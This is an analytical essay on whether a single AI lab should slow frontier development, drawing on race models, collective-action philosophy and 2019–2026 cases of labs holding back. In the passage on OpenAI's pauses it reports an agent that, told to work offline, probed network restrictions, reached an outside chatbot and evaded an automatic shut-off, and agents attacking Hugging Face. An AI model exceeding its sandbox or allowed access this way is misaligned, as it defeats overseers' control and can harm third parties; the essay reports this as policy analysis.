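In the five-developer case, when four developers slow and gain 100 together, the average effect is 25 each. At *p* = 0.5 the expected effect of one developer also happens to be 25, but at *p* = 0.1 it is 0.36, about a seventieth of that. So Budolfson is right that the average can be a very bad estimate of what one actor achieves. Kagan's rule, to multiply the chance by the size of the effect, still holds. Kagan meant his 1 in 25 only for a shopper with no special information, and Budolfson argues that we usually have some.

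Developers have more reason than shoppers to expect to be decisive, because there are few of them. But slack exists in AI too. Suppose that governments need two years to protect power grids, and that models able to attack the grids are certainly four years away. The grids will then be protected in time whether or not one lab brings those models three months closer. Fudenberg and Koh's model also has slack, since the danger is zero as long as the leading firm stays behind safety work. But if estimates of when the models will arrive range from one year to five, nobody can rely on the slack, and three months may well matter.

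### "If we don't, someone else will"

Replacement is the extent to which others do what an actor refrains from doing. Glover's example is a scientist who agrees to develop chemical weapons because somebody else would take the job anyway. Glover grants that this defense can be sound for someone who judges acts by their consequences, but he doubts that people who use it have considered all the consequences. The scientist could have done something useful instead that his replacement might not have done, and refusing on principle can make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues. Similarly, a company that declines a project frees its chips and staff for other work.

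Arms exporters use the same defense. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls it the "inconsequence argument" and quotes Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary. After police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at protesters, Hammond remarked that the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen points out that the argument holds only if the other supplier would sell the same quantity at the same price. An extra seller can lower prices, which lets an oppressive government buy more weapons. The seller also has to judge by the evidence available before the sale. If that evidence suggested the sale would make a difference, the seller can't excuse it by discovering later that another supplier was ready to sell.

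The difference an AI lab makes by giving up a project depends on how much of the work others would take over, how soon, and how carefully. Suppose a lab cancels a project that would have done 10 units of expected harm. If rivals do 60 percent of the same work with the same care, the harm is 6, and the lab has prevented 4. If they do all of it six months later, the delay may reduce the harm by giving safety research more time. In Gan's model, that research lowers the danger of a given capability level by about 40 percent in six months, which again leaves 6 units. But if rivals do 60 percent of the work and are twice as careless, the harm is 12, and the lab has made things worse by 2. In general, the remaining harm is 10 × *f* × *d* × *c*, where *f* is the share of the work that others take over, *d* is the share of the danger left after the delay, and *c* is the others' carelessness relative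 to the lab's. A lab that says "someone else will" is claiming that *f* × *d* × *c* is at least 1.

How easily others could replace an AI developer depends on the kind of work. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Any of them could offer a customer an ordinary chatbot, so an ordinary product is easy to replace. But the OECD also describes the market as dominated by a few firms because entry is expensive, and few of the 47 could take over a leading lab's most advanced training run.

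Replacement can be negative, meaning that other developers slow down too. In Gan's model, three labs each put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. When one lab almost stops, cutting its share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent, mainly because each has one fewer rival to beat. The risk falls to 57 percent, compared with 61 percent if they had not reacted. A rule holding all three labs to 0.06 percent would bring the risk down to 6 percent, so the lone lab achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would. Gan presents this as evidence that restraint by one lab is weak, but it is also evidence against the claim that such restraint does nothing, since a cut from 75 to 57 percent would be worth a great deal.

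Both readings assume that the labs' risks add together, and how rivals react depends on the market. With three labs, when one slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the commercial prize for leading is more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who leads, and speed up if it is less. Calibration cannot establish how rivals have reacted to actual restraint.

### Race models since 2013

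*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, assumes that the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and something in between if a rival's AI works. The teams' enmity is the amount by which this last payoff falls below 1.

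In a model of two competing AI teams, neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. Capability and corner-cutting count equally toward winning. In equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, each picks a safety level of one half, so a disaster happens half the time. With five teams the risk is 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so gives up less by being reckless. If there were two teams and each valued the other's success halfway between a disaster and its own success, both would choose complete safety.

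In this race, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each of the two hostile teams knows its own capability, or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes big risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. More teams generally mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

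Newer models mostly agree with the old result about the number of labs, but for different reasons. In Gan's model, labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 percent when there are four. The risk rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. With more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the danger as its own. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, the firms in their model race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

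Recent models give different answers on whether greater danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each of two players loses the same amount in a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss does not affect their decisions and a higher risk does not deter them. Fudenberg and Koh get a different answer because their two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the danger is low, both race. In a middle range they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, only holding back is stable. A firm that falls behind catches up, and then the two advance no faster than safety work does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries, self-interest can also favor a moratorium, because a country that would lose little by coming second has little reason to gamble.

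Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that firms sometimes wait too long to deploy because they want to learn from a rival's mistakes. They find a race to the bottom more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. If a lab's rivals would rather wait than overtake it, the lab loses less by slowing down than the teams in Armstrong's model would.

The largest change is that secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a firm can hide a new model for some months before releasing it, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking ranks. Ignorance protected the teams in the 2013 model because they chose their level of safety once and could not respond to what they learned. Companies in 2026 can respond, so the newer result is probably the better guide for them. It also gives a lab another reason to let outsiders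 see its unreleased models, provided that its rivals can still change course when they find out.

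## Reasons to do one's part when no one is decisive

A developer can honestly calculate that its choice changes nothing. In the five-developer case, this happens when hardly any of the others will slow down, and also when all four will. Someone who judges acts only by the difference they make will then permit the lab to race. But every lab can reason the same way, and together they may end up in a race that most of them wanted to avoid. LSE's *New paper by Nikhil Venkatesh on structural injustice* (2023) explains that cases like this trouble moral theorists as well as the people who have to decide what to do.

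Philosophers have proposed several reasons for doing one's part anyway. Some of them demand less of a lone lab than they first seem to.

### Two gunmen

Two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to let both of them off. Parfit (1984) concluded in *Reasons and Persons* that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms nobody.

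The simpler approach of crediting each person with an equal share of what the group does can lead to worse choices. Suppose floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them out. If a fifth person joins, each one's share is twenty lives. The fifth could instead go elsewhere and save ten people on her own. If she counts shares, she will join the four, who could have saved the miners without her, and the ten will die.

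Shares can also mislead in the other direction. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines a benefit worth 50 units that needs sixty people, of whom fifty-nine have already joined. The sixtieth person's share would be slightly less than 1, so if he went by his share and could do 1 unit of good elsewhere, he would leave, and all 50 units would be lost.

Parfit's principle concerns the combined effect of a set of acts. Suppose three labs race and a disaster follows that any one of them would have caused alone. On his 1984 view, all three act wrongly, and none is excused because the other two would have caused the disaster anyway. He defines the group that does the harm as the smallest group that could have prevented it if all its members had acted differently. So if one lab has already published the weights of a dangerous model, a lab that later trains a similar model to build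 defenses doesn't belong to the group that did the harm.

Parfit took the argument back four years later in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, writing that "The mistake was mine." He had come to think that the gunmen together act wrongly although, strictly speaking, neither does so individually. In his view, we hold against each man what he intended and had reason to expect when he fired. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone. If they had arranged it beforehand, each did wrong in agreeing, because at that point the other's shot was not yet certain.

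The last case is relevant to AI companies. A lab that has spent a year announcing that it will never be the first to slow down has helped make it certain that its rivals will race, so it can't use that certainty as an excuse for racing too.

### Flat valleys and lower peaks

Parfit's 1988 draft also contains an idea that is more useful to a lab than the principle he withdrew in it. He pictures the possible outcomes as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher. Two people who have both chosen badly may be in a flat valley, where neither can improve the outcome alone but neither does any harm by trying. Or they may be on a lower peak, where either would make the outcome worse by changing course alone, although together they could reach the summit.

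In the two-lab table, the world gets 10 if both labs slow, 4 if both race and 1 if only one slows. Two racing labs are on a lower peak, because either would make the outcome worse by slowing alone. If a lone slowdown also left the world at 4, they would be in a flat valley. Lab A could then slow without making the outcome worse, and the world would gain 6 if Lab B slowed as well. So Lab A should slow if there is any chance that Lab B will.

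Real valleys are rarely flat, since most failed attempts leave the world somewhat worse off. If a lone slowdown left the world at 3.9 instead of 4, Lab A should still slow if it thought B had at least about a 2 percent chance of slowing. In the original table, where a lone slowdown leaves the world 3 points worse off, that chance must be at least 25 percent. A developer that says "there is no point in going first" should therefore say whether going first would do harm or merely fail, because if it would merely fail, even a small chance that others will also slow is reason enough to go first.

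As Parfit accepts, none of this gives a lab reason to slow down if it is certain its rivals will race. But that certainty is hard to justify about companies whose heads endorsed the same essay on pacing in a single day.

### Cooperating with whoever is cooperating

Regan's standard example has two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the world is worth 10. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth 0. Suppose that neither pushes. Whiff has done the best he could given Poof's choice, because pushing alone would have lowered the value from 6 to 0, and the same is true of Poof. So two people can each obey the rule "do whatever has the best results" and still fall 4 units short. Likewise, when the two labs both race, each has chosen the best act given what the other does, but they have missed the best joint outcome.

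It seems obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. Regan doesn't dispute this, but he points out that it doesn't follow from the rule, under which Whiff should push only if Poof does. Under a different rule, everyone should do whatever would be best if everyone did it. Whiff and Poof would then both push, but a lab would also have to slow down even if its rival was certain to race, leaving the world with 1 instead of 4.

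Regan wanted a theory whose followers, however many there are, always produce the best results they can together, given how everyone else behaves. He argued that no theory of the form "do the act that..." can guarantee this. His own theory is that each agent should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. An agent who follows it first gets ready to take part, then works out who else is ready and what the rest will do, and finally does his part in the best plan for those who are ready.

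In the example of the five developers, the risk falls only if at least four of them slow, and each lab that slows loses 5. If only three labs are ready to cooperate, their best plan is not to slow, since each would lose 5 without reducing the risk. They should instead do something that three labs can achieve, such as sharing what they learn about dangerous model behavior. If a fourth lab becomes ready to cooperate, all four should slow.

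In an example that Regan borrows from the philosopher Colin Strang, a volunteer turns up alone at a lifeboat that needs a crew of two. He can't launch it, but he should stay on the beach in case someone else comes. Similarly, a lab with no willing partner may keep racing, but it has to look for a partner and be prepared to stop as soon as one appears.

Cooperators have difficulty recognizing one another. Lab A wants to know whether lab B is ready to cooperate, but that depends partly on what B thinks of A, which depends on what A thinks of B, and so on. If two willing labs each mistake the other for a racer, both will race. Regan answers with a long but finite decision procedure in which each cooperator needs to know only that the others will act on the best plan as they see it.

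Parfit thought this machinery was unnecessary. On his view, each lab chose rightly given what the other did, but the two together chose wrongly, and each lab should predict what the other will do and choose accordingly. His objection is mostly theoretical and makes little practical difference, because either way a lab has to find out whether its rival is ready and let the rival see that it is ready too.

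### Reasoning as a team

Economists and philosophers, including Michael Bacharach, Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, reached a similar point from a simple game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose Hi or Lo without talking. They do best if both choose Hi, less well if both choose Lo, and worst if their choices differ. Hi looks like the only sensible choice. Yet a player who asks "what should I do, given what she will do?" learns only to match the other player, which could mean choosing Lo.

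A player who uses joint-action reasoning asks "what should we do, and what is my part in it?" She sees that both players choosing Hi is better than both choosing Lo, so she plays her part by choosing Hi. Woodard (2017), in *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons*, describes this as comparing opposite corners of the payoff table. Neither player could move from one corner to the other by changing only her own choice.

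In Hi-Lo, it makes sense for the players to reason as "we" because they rank the outcomes in the same way. Two labs that both prefer a joint slowdown to a race can reason like this. A lab that doesn't want a slowdown at all, which seems to be Meta's position, ranks the outcomes differently, so asking "what should we do?" will not lead it to slow down.

Each lab must also think it likely enough that the other reasons in the same way. Let *q* be the probability that Lab B reasons as a team member, and suppose that otherwise B races. If team members slow, the world can expect 10*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 9*q*. If team members race, both labs race and the world gets 4 for certain. So Lab A should slow only if *q* is above one third. This is higher than the 25 percent that A needed when it took B's conduct as fixed, because if A races now, a like-minded B races too and the world gets 4, whereas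 racing beside a lab that slowed gave it only 1.

Suppose Lab A's rival slows only because it is short of chips. Woodard reads Gold and Sugden as holding that players have reasons as members of a team only if the others have the intentions that make them a team. His counterexample is a saboteur who tries to spoil the result but blunders so reliably that he always chooses Hi. A partner who knows this should surely choose Hi too. If so, Lab A should slow when its rival does, even if the rival slows only for lack of chips, because both will then be slowing. The rival's motive matters only as evidence of what it will do once it has chips.

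Parfit doubted that anybody needs a special kind of reasoning to solve Hi-Lo. Selfish players will solve it too, because each can predict that the other will choose the option that stands out. This idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, and it implies that people should sometimes choose a slightly worse option. Suppose that two rescuers who can't communicate may each go to one of three places. They will save nine people if both go to A, ten if both go to B, ten if both go to C, and nobody if they go to different places. They should both go to A, because B and C are alike and A stands out, so each will expect to find the other there.

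Competition law limits what AI companies may say to one another about slowing down, so they are partly in the position of those rescuers. If several limits would be about equally good, a plan that one company has published and everyone has read may work better as a common choice than a slightly superior plan that nobody knows about.

### Helping without making the difference

Ten thousand people lie in a desert, suffering from thirst. Ten thousand others each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the thirsty. One pint gives each thirsty person a ten-thousandth of a pint, which is less than a drop and too little to feel. No single pint therefore seems to make any difference, even though all of them together would end the suffering.

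Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, adapts this example from Parfit and argues that a good answer has to show that one pint is of some use. Some philosophers say instead that a donor should give because she will then be taking part in the relief. But if her pint is useless, it is hard to see why pouring it in counts as taking part in relief. If it counts because it expresses concern for the thirsty, the donor could express that concern without giving any water, for example by holding up a banner.

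Reasons based on what an action expresses face a serious problem when applied to AI companies. If a lab ought to slow down mainly to show that it takes the danger seriously, it can show that just as well by signing an open letter and continuing to train at full speed.

In her own account, set out in 2017, Nefsky argues that people can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Roughly, an act helps if it could be part of what causes the outcome and if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen for lack of such acts. Adding a pint of water to the cart helps the thirsty as long as the cart might end up too empty. If Bill Gates has a machine ready that is certain to fill the cart, the outcome is already settled and the pint doesn't help them.

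On this account, a lab that slows down helps as long as it is not yet settled whether enough labs will slow down. If the rivals are certain to race, the outcome is settled, as it is with Gates's machine, and the lab no longer has this reason to slow down.

*The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) concludes that the account fails all three of Nefsky's conditions for a successful solution. *What is the point of helping?* argues that the account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem to make no difference, it can't be the reason the account gives.

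The idea of helping is also less useful for a handful of companies than for the ten thousand donors. If it is uncertain whether four of five labs will slow, there is normally some chance that exactly three of the others will, which would make the fifth lab decisive. An expected-value calculation then already gives that lab a reason to slow, and it shows how strong the reason is, which the idea of helping doesn't. A lab can still use the banner example to check that its proposed part in a slowdown would be worth something if the others did the same.

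### Taking part knowingly

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that someone who acts intending to do her part in a joint project shares authorship of what the group does, however little difference she made, and can say "we did it" along with the rest.

An engineer who improves one component of a model intends it to contribute to the whole, so she shares responsibility for the model even if a colleague would have done the work in her place. Jacob Coxon seems to have reasoned this way when he left Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to a race. This reasoning fits rival labs much less well than it fits people inside one lab, because rivals have no joint project and each would be glad if the others fell behind.

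A looser version of the account, from Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren, says that a person takes part in what a group does if she knowingly adds to whatever causes the outcome, such as the water in the cart or the greenhouse gas in the air. Nefsky offers a counterexample in which two villains open the locks of a canal to drown a man who is walking along the bottom and can't swim. A bystander slips into the water to save him, and her body raises the level by far too little to matter. The looser account implies that she is taking part in the drowning, which is plainly false.

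The founders of a safety-minded lab may see themselves as that bystander, since they joined the race to make it less dangerous. But the bystander is innocent because she makes no difference to the water level, and Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. If the water rises noticeably every time a rescuer gets in, her good intentions aren't enough, and she has to show that she prevents more harm than she adds.

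Kutz's account therefore gives a lab only a limited reason to stop. It may explain why a company should refuse some work, such as helping a customer build a weapon, even when another company is certain to accept. By refusing, the company avoids taking part in a wrong. Nefsky is right to treat avoiding participation in a wrong and preventing it as separate problems. A lab that stops for this reason should not claim to have made the world safer.

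### When the others refuse

Suppose Sereeta plans to vote for the Purple Party, although she knows that hardly anyone agrees with her and that its candidate will lose. She reasons that the voters *could* elect the party, that this would be best, and that voting for it is her part. Woodard thinks this does give her a reason. He holds that people can have a reason to play their part in a good pattern of action as long as the others are able to play theirs, even if they won't. On this view, every lab has some reason to slow down while its rivals race, since all of them could slow down.

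One objection is that this is reckless, since a driver who moves to the other side of the road because it would be better if everyone drove there will kill somebody. Woodard replies that there is more than one kind of reason. The driver does have a reason to play her part, but the effects of driving there alone are a much stronger reason against it. Lab A likewise has a reason to slow, but a stronger reason not to if slowing alone would take the world from 4 to 1.

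Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation*, a review of an earlier book by Woodard, shows how the two kinds of reason work in an example by Bernard Williams. A captain is about to shoot twenty captives, but will spare nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Jim has a reason to refuse, because refusing is his part in the ideal pattern, in which nobody shoots anybody, but the reason to save nineteen people outweighs it. Many people feel that Jim should shoot and also that something counts against it, and Woodard's view explains both reactions.

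When acting alone does neither good nor harm, the reason to play one's part can decide what one ought to do. Woodard imagines Paddy and Compo, who would achieve some environmental benefit if each cut his carbon emissions by 100 grams. But whenever Paddy cuts his by 100 grams, Compo raises his by the same amount. Paddy's cut achieves nothing, yet it is still his part in something good that the two of them could do.

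Compo resembles a rival that takes over all of any project another lab gives up, just as fast and with just as much care. Giving up the project would then leave the amount of harm unchanged, and if the lab also lost nothing by it, Woodard's reason would be enough to justify giving it up. In practice the lab would lose something, so whether it should give up the project depends on how strong that reason is.

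The view's weakest point is how much weight it gives the reason to play one's part. It seems natural that this reason should be stronger when more is at stake. Suppose it weighs a thousandth as much as the good everyone could do together, and suppose a joint slowdown would save 8 billion lives. The reason for one lab to slow would then count for as much as 8 million lives, and the lab ought to slow alone even if doing so would get a million people killed. People who believe AI threatens everyone would face this result most often.

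Woodard later gave up the view that we have reasons to join patterns in which the others won't take part. A defender could say instead that a large enough harm always overrides the reason to play one's part. That avoids the disaster, but there is no obvious way to decide how large the harm must be.

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people who do their share don't have to make up for those who don't. In his view, morality can't require a person to sacrifice more than she would have to if everybody complied. Suppose a joint slowdown would require each of five labs to sacrifice 5 units. A lab whose rivals race may still have to sacrifice 5, but not the full 25. It should make that sacrifice wherever it does the most good as things stand, which might mean better security or more outside testing rather than slowing down.

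Murphy's limit, that no one has to do more than their fair share when others fail to do theirs, may ask too little in an emergency. If two children are drowning and the only other adult walks away, the adult who stays shouldn't stop after saving one because she has done her half. The limit is more convincing for a burden that goes on for years, like giving to the poor. A lab that believes AI could soon cause a catastrophe is claiming that there is an emergency, so it can't easily excuse itself by saying it has already done its fair share.

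When other labs slow, fairness can give a lab a reason to slow too, even if the risk is already low enough without it. Suppose four of the five developers are certain to slow, which is enough to bring the risk down. Parfit holds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is already large enough, so as far as the risk goes, the fifth lab may carry on. But it would be taking customers from the companies whose slowing makes it safer. The four could fairly complain that it was free-riding, and Parfit lists a reluctance to free-ride among the motives that solve such problems in practice. A lab whose rivals are all racing isn't free-riding on anyone, so this complaint gives it no reason to slow.

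*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if a lone cooperator's rivals are certain to do harm whatever she does, "delusional attempts" to cooperate with them are pointless, and the fault lies with the rivals. Most of the philosophers discussed here would tell a lab not to pause alone if doing so would make things worse. Parfit would say that the lab is on a lower peak, Regan that it has nobody to cooperate with, and Woodard that the bad effects outweigh its reason to play its part. The lab would have to pause anyway only under a rule of acting as if everyone would join in, or if it had a Woodard-style reason that grows without limit.

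### The duty to get organized

Even if a lab is permitted to keep racing for now because it has no partners, it can still be at fault for having none. Parfit argued in 1984 that someone who has done the best act open to her hasn't necessarily done what she ought. She should have asked whether she belonged to a group that could have done better, and if she could have persuaded the group to act, she ought to have done so.

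Other philosophers have made this duty their main subject. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be responsible for failing to organize itself when someone obviously must act. Stephanie Collins describes individuals' duties to take steps toward forming a group that can do what none of them can do alone. Anne Schwenkenbecher allows that unorganized people can hold a duty jointly. But Woodard counts her among those who think that a person has a reason to play her part only if the joint action would then happen. On a view like hers, a lab has no duty to play its part in a slowdown until the others agree, so getting their agreement comes first.

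A lab can almost always offer to slow if the other lab does, on terms that let each check the other. In the two-lab table, if Lab B refuses Lab A's offer, both race and the world gets 4, as it would have anyway. If B accepts, the world gets 10. Slowing alone would make the outcome worse than if both raced, but offering to slow would not, so A should make the offer however poor the odds. The offer must be believable. Parfit describes a similar solution, in which each person promises to do his part on condition that all the others make the same promise, and notes that it works only among people who keep their promises.

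Beyond the offer, the duty becomes vaguer. Persuading rivals takes time and money, and the result benefits every lab, including those that did nothing, so each may wait for another to begin. Parfit notices this second dilemma behind the original one, and observes that in most large groups each member's effort makes too small a difference to be worthwhile for him. The problem should be milder among five companies than among five million commuters, because five chief executives can talk to one another directly. The table gives a rough idea of how much effort the duty requires. If a year of diplomacy would raise the chance of a joint slowdown by 10 percentage points, it is worth 0.6 units to the world, since a joint slowdown is 6 units better than a race. A lab should be willing to sacrifice up to about that much, measured in the same units.

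Held's condition that the need to act be obvious is harder for AI labs to meet than for strangers at the scene of an accident. The labs disagree about whether a slowdown is needed, and those that think it is disagree about how long it should last and what it should cover. Her argument therefore gives more support to a duty to set up some body in which the labs could settle these questions than to a duty to accept any particular limit.

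A lab could also pretend to cooperate by offering terms it knows its rivals will reject and then blaming them for the race. Outsiders can test for this by asking whether the lab would accept the same terms from a rival, and by looking at how it has answered the offers it has already received.

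## What has happened when one developer held back

A lab that slows down first, without waiting for an agreement, has to guess whether its rivals will copy it, ignore it, or take over the work and customers it gives up. Developers have held something back several times since 2019, but these cases are only weak evidence of how rivals respond. Nobody can observe what the rivals would have done otherwise, and most of what outsiders know about each case comes from the company that held back.

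### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it considered too dangerous to release in full. It published a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the strategy came from OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei led the researchers who built the model.

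Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version of the model but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy in August, three months before OpenAI released the full model. One other team was therefore enough to undo much of OpenAI's restraint. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile, because a model that weak might have done little harm whenever it was released.

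By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the rush to build chatbots began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The delay may have postponed the rush by some months, but nobody knows how the public would have received Claude in the summer of 2022. Rivals had little chance to copy the decision, since Anthropic explained it publicly only in 2023.

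Anthropic held back a much stronger model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. In April it called Mythos too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorized group gained access to it on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei wrote in October that the hold had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If he is right, rivals used the four months to narrow the gap. But the lead may have shrunk for other reasons, and he has an interest in describing the sacrifice as large.

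### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed its own accidents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, attributes the slowdown to an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also tightened its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it monitored. Staff had to pause any activity that triggered an alert unless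 they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal," according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026). Altman wanted the whole industry to coordinate on safety standards, but OpenAI acted without waiting for that, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

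A month later, the new safeguards failed. On September 20, an agent was supposed to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, it probed the network restrictions until it reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and sent it 18 requests for help. The automatic shut-off did not work, and staff stopped the agent by hand two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the company responded by pausing all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and run its own attacks on the system to look for other gaps.

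Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model.

OpenAI said on November 30 that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but it has not put a figure on that cost. These pauses also don't show what a lab would do without an embarrassing accident behind it. OpenAI's own rules required it to slow down if a model reached the Critical level, and it would have had trouble defending business as usual after the Hugging Face incident. The September escape also shows that a pause helps only as much as the work done during it, since two weeks of repairs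 in August had left a hole in the network controls.

### Anthropic's voluntary delay

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of what a lab will do unprompted. In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in full. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

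The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it moved technical staff to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any newly trained model that "advances the frontier" for research on more capable models, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait, which doesn't apply to safety research, gives people time to study a model before the company uses it to help build the next one.

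Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from his group, the AI Futures Project, that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Both judgments can be true, since customers may get a model six weeks late while research for the next one hardly slows.

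Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, which got less attention. He estimates that if Anthropic keeps it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research, it will delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He projects that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are middle estimates with wide uncertainty, and they come from a model of how AI research speeds itself up, which nobody has been able to test against events.

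Outsiders can't easily check that the delay took place. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a blatant deception. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. But it also found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, believes that the company moved something. METR's staff, who work inside Anthropic, would be well placed to confirm the dates.

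Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track a major stock index had to buy the shares at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Still, it counts a little against the fear that a lab that slows down alone will immediately lose its backers.

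### Whether rivals slowed down

No developer visibly stopped because a rival had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after OpenAI's agent got out, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These dates are weak evidence that the example failed, because companies release models months after training them. A decision to slow down in September would show up in a company's products only the following year.

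Rivals may also have responded in less visible ways. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noticed that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn had delayed it by about as much time as Anthropic then gave up. If so, OpenAI's pauses meant that Anthropic lost less ground by delaying, as in an assurance game. The order of events fits, since Anthropic disclosed its delay about five weeks after OpenAI's second pause began. But Amodei doesn't mention OpenAI's pauses as a reason, and the reasons he gave may be the only ones he had.

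On November 30 the two companies' leaders made their cases within hours of each other. Grande (2026) noted that both pointed to their own decisions to pause testing and releases when models fell short. Yet after four months of these pauses, OpenAI still complained that it couldn't tell what standards its rivals kept, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

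### Outsiders with desks

Rivals have copied embedded evaluators faster than any other practice a single lab has started. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators the same day, and by the end of September the White House accord had committed six companies to outside checks of some kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work, 33 days after the promise.

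The speed doesn't prove that Anthropic caused all of this. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and politicians were pressing every company for outside checks before the midterm elections. OpenAI's promise is the strongest evidence of Anthropic's influence, because Altman made it within hours, in reply to Amodei's essay.

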